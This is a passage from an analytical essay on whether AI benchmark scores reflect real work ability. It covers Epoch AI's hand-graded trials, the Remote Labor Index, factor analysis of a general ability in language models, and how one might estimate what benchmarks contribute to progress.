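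Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a further round in November, in which staff again graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, another reason to be careful about letting AI models grade benchmarks.

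A buyer who relied on the index would have expected the two models to do about equally well. The 17-point gap is a less certain guide to how much they would differ on other tasks. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and a model's score on a task typically differed by 20 points from its overall level, each model's average would have a standard error of about six points. The difference between the two models would have a standard error of about 8.5 points. The gap is twice that, so it probably reflects a real difference at this kind of work, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

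The finding that no model met the standard on any task leaves out some progress, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now use AI for part of that work. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult. But if a job had 20 tasks and the testers dropped each one as soon as a model could do it, they could report that models had mastered none of the remaining tasks even after AI had taken over half of the job.

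A gap between benchmarks and work can also have causes other than Goodhart's law. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores may outpace economic effects. Many benchmarks compare models with earlier models rather than with people, many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test, as schools coach pupils for a college entrance exam. Only training for the test is an example of Goodhart's law. A benchmark of easily graded tasks would overstate how well models do office work even if no developer had trained for it.

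To blame the gap on developers who aim at benchmarks, one would have to show that the gap widened when they did so. METR's study of code that maintainers would accept found only weak evidence of this. In Epoch AI's trials, the best results have gone from failure on every task in Ho's trial to 65% and then 82%. The trials used different tasks and grading methods, so these figures don't give a reliable rate of progress, but they suggest that ability outside the benchmarks was rising too.

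### Freelance projects and specialist work

The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test because it counts only finished work that a client would accept. It consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, each of which a professional has already completed for pay. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

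Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. Even so, the best result rose to more than six times its original level, which would be very surprising if developers had only learned to pass other people's tests. The best of these models still failed about five projects in six.

This kind of marking exaggerates the distance between models and professionals in one respect. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then

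chance of an acceptable project = 0.9²⁰ = 12%

If the model's reliability on each requirement rises from 90% to 98%, the chance of an acceptable project rises to 67%. A benchmark that scores each requirement separately would show a gain of eight points, while a client would get more than five times as many usable projects. Models can therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on the economy, and then become useful quite quickly.

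Models also rank differently on different kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks, whereas Epoch AI's staff rated that model's work well below Fable 5.2's. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. It leaves out industries such as government and real estate because its makers want to follow the most advanced models in the fields where they expect those models to matter most.

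These rankings don't contradict each other. A chip designer and a research organisation could reasonably choose different models for their work. But if a benchmark's makers present it as a measure of professional work in general, they should explain how they chose the professions, because that choice can determine which model ranks first.

### Whether one general ability explains the scores

If a single general ability lay behind all of a model's scores, an improvement on one benchmark would be good evidence of improvement elsewhere. Psychologists study the same question about people with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between many tests. With one factor, the equation is:

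score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *aⱼ* + *bⱼgᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the model's general ability, *aⱼ* reflects how easy the benchmark is, *bⱼ* is how strongly its scores depend on general ability, and *eᵢⱼ* is everything else, including luck and preparation for that benchmark.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for about 85% of the variation in their scores. The study that gave every model equal practice before the test found a similar figure. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors fitted better in a sample of 29 models and 27 tasks. It labelled them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

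Even with a very strong general factor, two leading models can score quite differently on the same benchmark. If the factor explains 86% of the variation in scores, and scores across all models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the remainder has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.14, or about 7.5 points. Two models with the same general ability would then differ by about eight points on a typical benchmark, and by 17 points or more about one time in nine. Epoch AI's result is therefore compatible with a general factor.

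Recent top scores show the same mixture of general and specific ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A much weaker model would be behind both on every version. But the overall index hides the difference that may matter most to somebody choosing between the two.

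A general factor in benchmark scores might also partly reflect an ability to do benchmarks. Most of the tests in these studies used short questions with answers that a program could mark, so a model that had learned to handle that format would do better on all of them. Some tests also share material. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks in their review reused existing benchmarks or exams. If two benchmarks share questions, their scores will correlate for that reason alone, and a model that has memorised the shared questions will appear to have improved at both.

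Many of these benchmarks also lack evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Correlation with another benchmark that has the same weakness doesn't provide that evidence. Epoch AI's tasks and the Remote Labor Index are useful here because people judge the finished work, so a model can't succeed by mastering a question format.

A correlation between abilities also does not show that improving one will improve the others. Pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be good at French, but a mathematics tutor will not improve a pupil's French. Similarly, models that do well on one benchmark may do well on others because they are larger, and aiming at one benchmark might not improve the rest. In Apple's experiment with training data, for example, aiming at ten benchmarks left models worse at 39 others.

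### What would have happened without the benchmarks

Models have clearly become better at mathematics and at some kinds of paid work. To attribute this improvement to benchmarks, we would have to compare it with van Basshuysen's baseline, which here is the progress that would have occurred without benchmarks. There are good reasons to think that this progress would have been considerable.

One explanation for rising ability is that larger models trained on more data improve predictably. Nguyen notes that scaling laws, which relate a model's errors in predicting text to its size, its data and the computation used in training, hold across many orders of magnitude. A company could have followed these laws without testing its models on exam questions. The study of training on the test task supports this explanation for academic knowledge, since newer models did not know noticeably more than older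 ones trained with the same amount of computation. Any large growth in such knowledge would then have come mainly from more computation.

Better training methods are harder to separate from benchmarks, because developers often choose between methods by comparing scores. If a team tries ten methods and keeps the one with the best results in mathematics, the method caused the improvement, but the team used it because of the benchmark. Without the benchmark, the team might have chosen a worse method, or it might have found the same one through a private test or complaints from users. "Without benchmarks" could therefore mean without one famous test, any public tests, or any measurement. Removing FrontierMath alone might have changed very little, since companies had other mathematics problems to aim at. Removing all measurement would probably have changed a lot, but no company would have worked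 without measurement.

Researchers can try to estimate the effect by comparing abilities that have strong benchmarks with abilities that don't. Nguyen suggests continual learning as an example of an ability without them. A system with this ability would adapt to new information over a long period without expensive retraining, as an employee does in the first months of a job. Current systems can't do this, and Nguyen suggests that the weakness may persist partly because strong benchmarks are lacking. This fits the idea that benchmarks drive progress, since models have improved enormously at mathematics and programming, which have many benchmarks.

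But the suggestion is a conjecture, and the contrast has other possible explanations. Continual learning may be harder, since neural networks tend to forget what they learned before when they learn from new data. It is also harder to test. A mathematics problem takes minutes and has a definite answer, while a test of continual learning might have to follow a model through months of varied work. Being easy to test also makes an ability easier to train, because a program that marks benchmark answers can mark practice answers too. Models might therefore have improved just as quickly at mathematics and programming without published leaderboards, if companies had still used automatic marking in training.

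An ability may also have a strong benchmark because it was already improving. Researchers tend to write benchmarks for abilities that models are beginning to acquire, because a test on which every model scores zero can't show which method is better. It is difficult to know how much abilities without benchmarks have improved, so there is little good data for comparing them with abilities that have benchmarks.

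A recent result from a video game suggests that an ability can improve quickly without a benchmark of its own. Mantell and Stewart describe SpireClimb, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2026 to test models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game almost ten years old. Within six months, the leading models had gone from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic level. The benchmark did not exist yet during those months, so developers could hardly have been aiming at it.

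Models know a lot about the game from their training data, so the researchers also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. That level is easier in the sequel, where the best human players win about 95% of the time, compared with 85% in the original. But if Astra had depended entirely on memorised advice about the old game, it would probably have done badly at the new one. Benchmarks may still have contributed to its skill, because developers had been training models for other tests that involve operating a computer over many steps.

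That possibility is a problem for any comparison of this kind. Suppose that models can do 30% of tasks with maps and 30% of tasks with railway timetables. Somebody publishes a popular benchmark for maps only, and two years later the figures on independent tests are 70% and 50%. The obvious estimate is

effect of the benchmark = (70 − 30) − (50 − 30) = 20 points

If practice with maps also made models ten points better at timetables, then only ten of the 20 points that models gained on timetables would have occurred anyway. The benchmark's real effect on maps would then be 30 points, and the comparison would underestimate it by a third. The more general the abilities a benchmark encourages, the more a comparison with other abilities will underestimate its effect.

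An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. An organisation could write tests for 20 abilities, publish ten of them, chosen at random, as benchmarks, and keep the other ten secret. It would also hold back a set of different tasks for each of the 20 abilities, to measure the ability itself and not just performance on the published questions. Choosing at random would make it less likely that the published tests mainly covered the abilities that were easiest to train. The organisation would have to pay for 20 good tests, persuade developers to care about the ten it published, and wait a year or more for a result. The experiment would still underestimate the effect of publishing if practice on the published abilities also improved the others.
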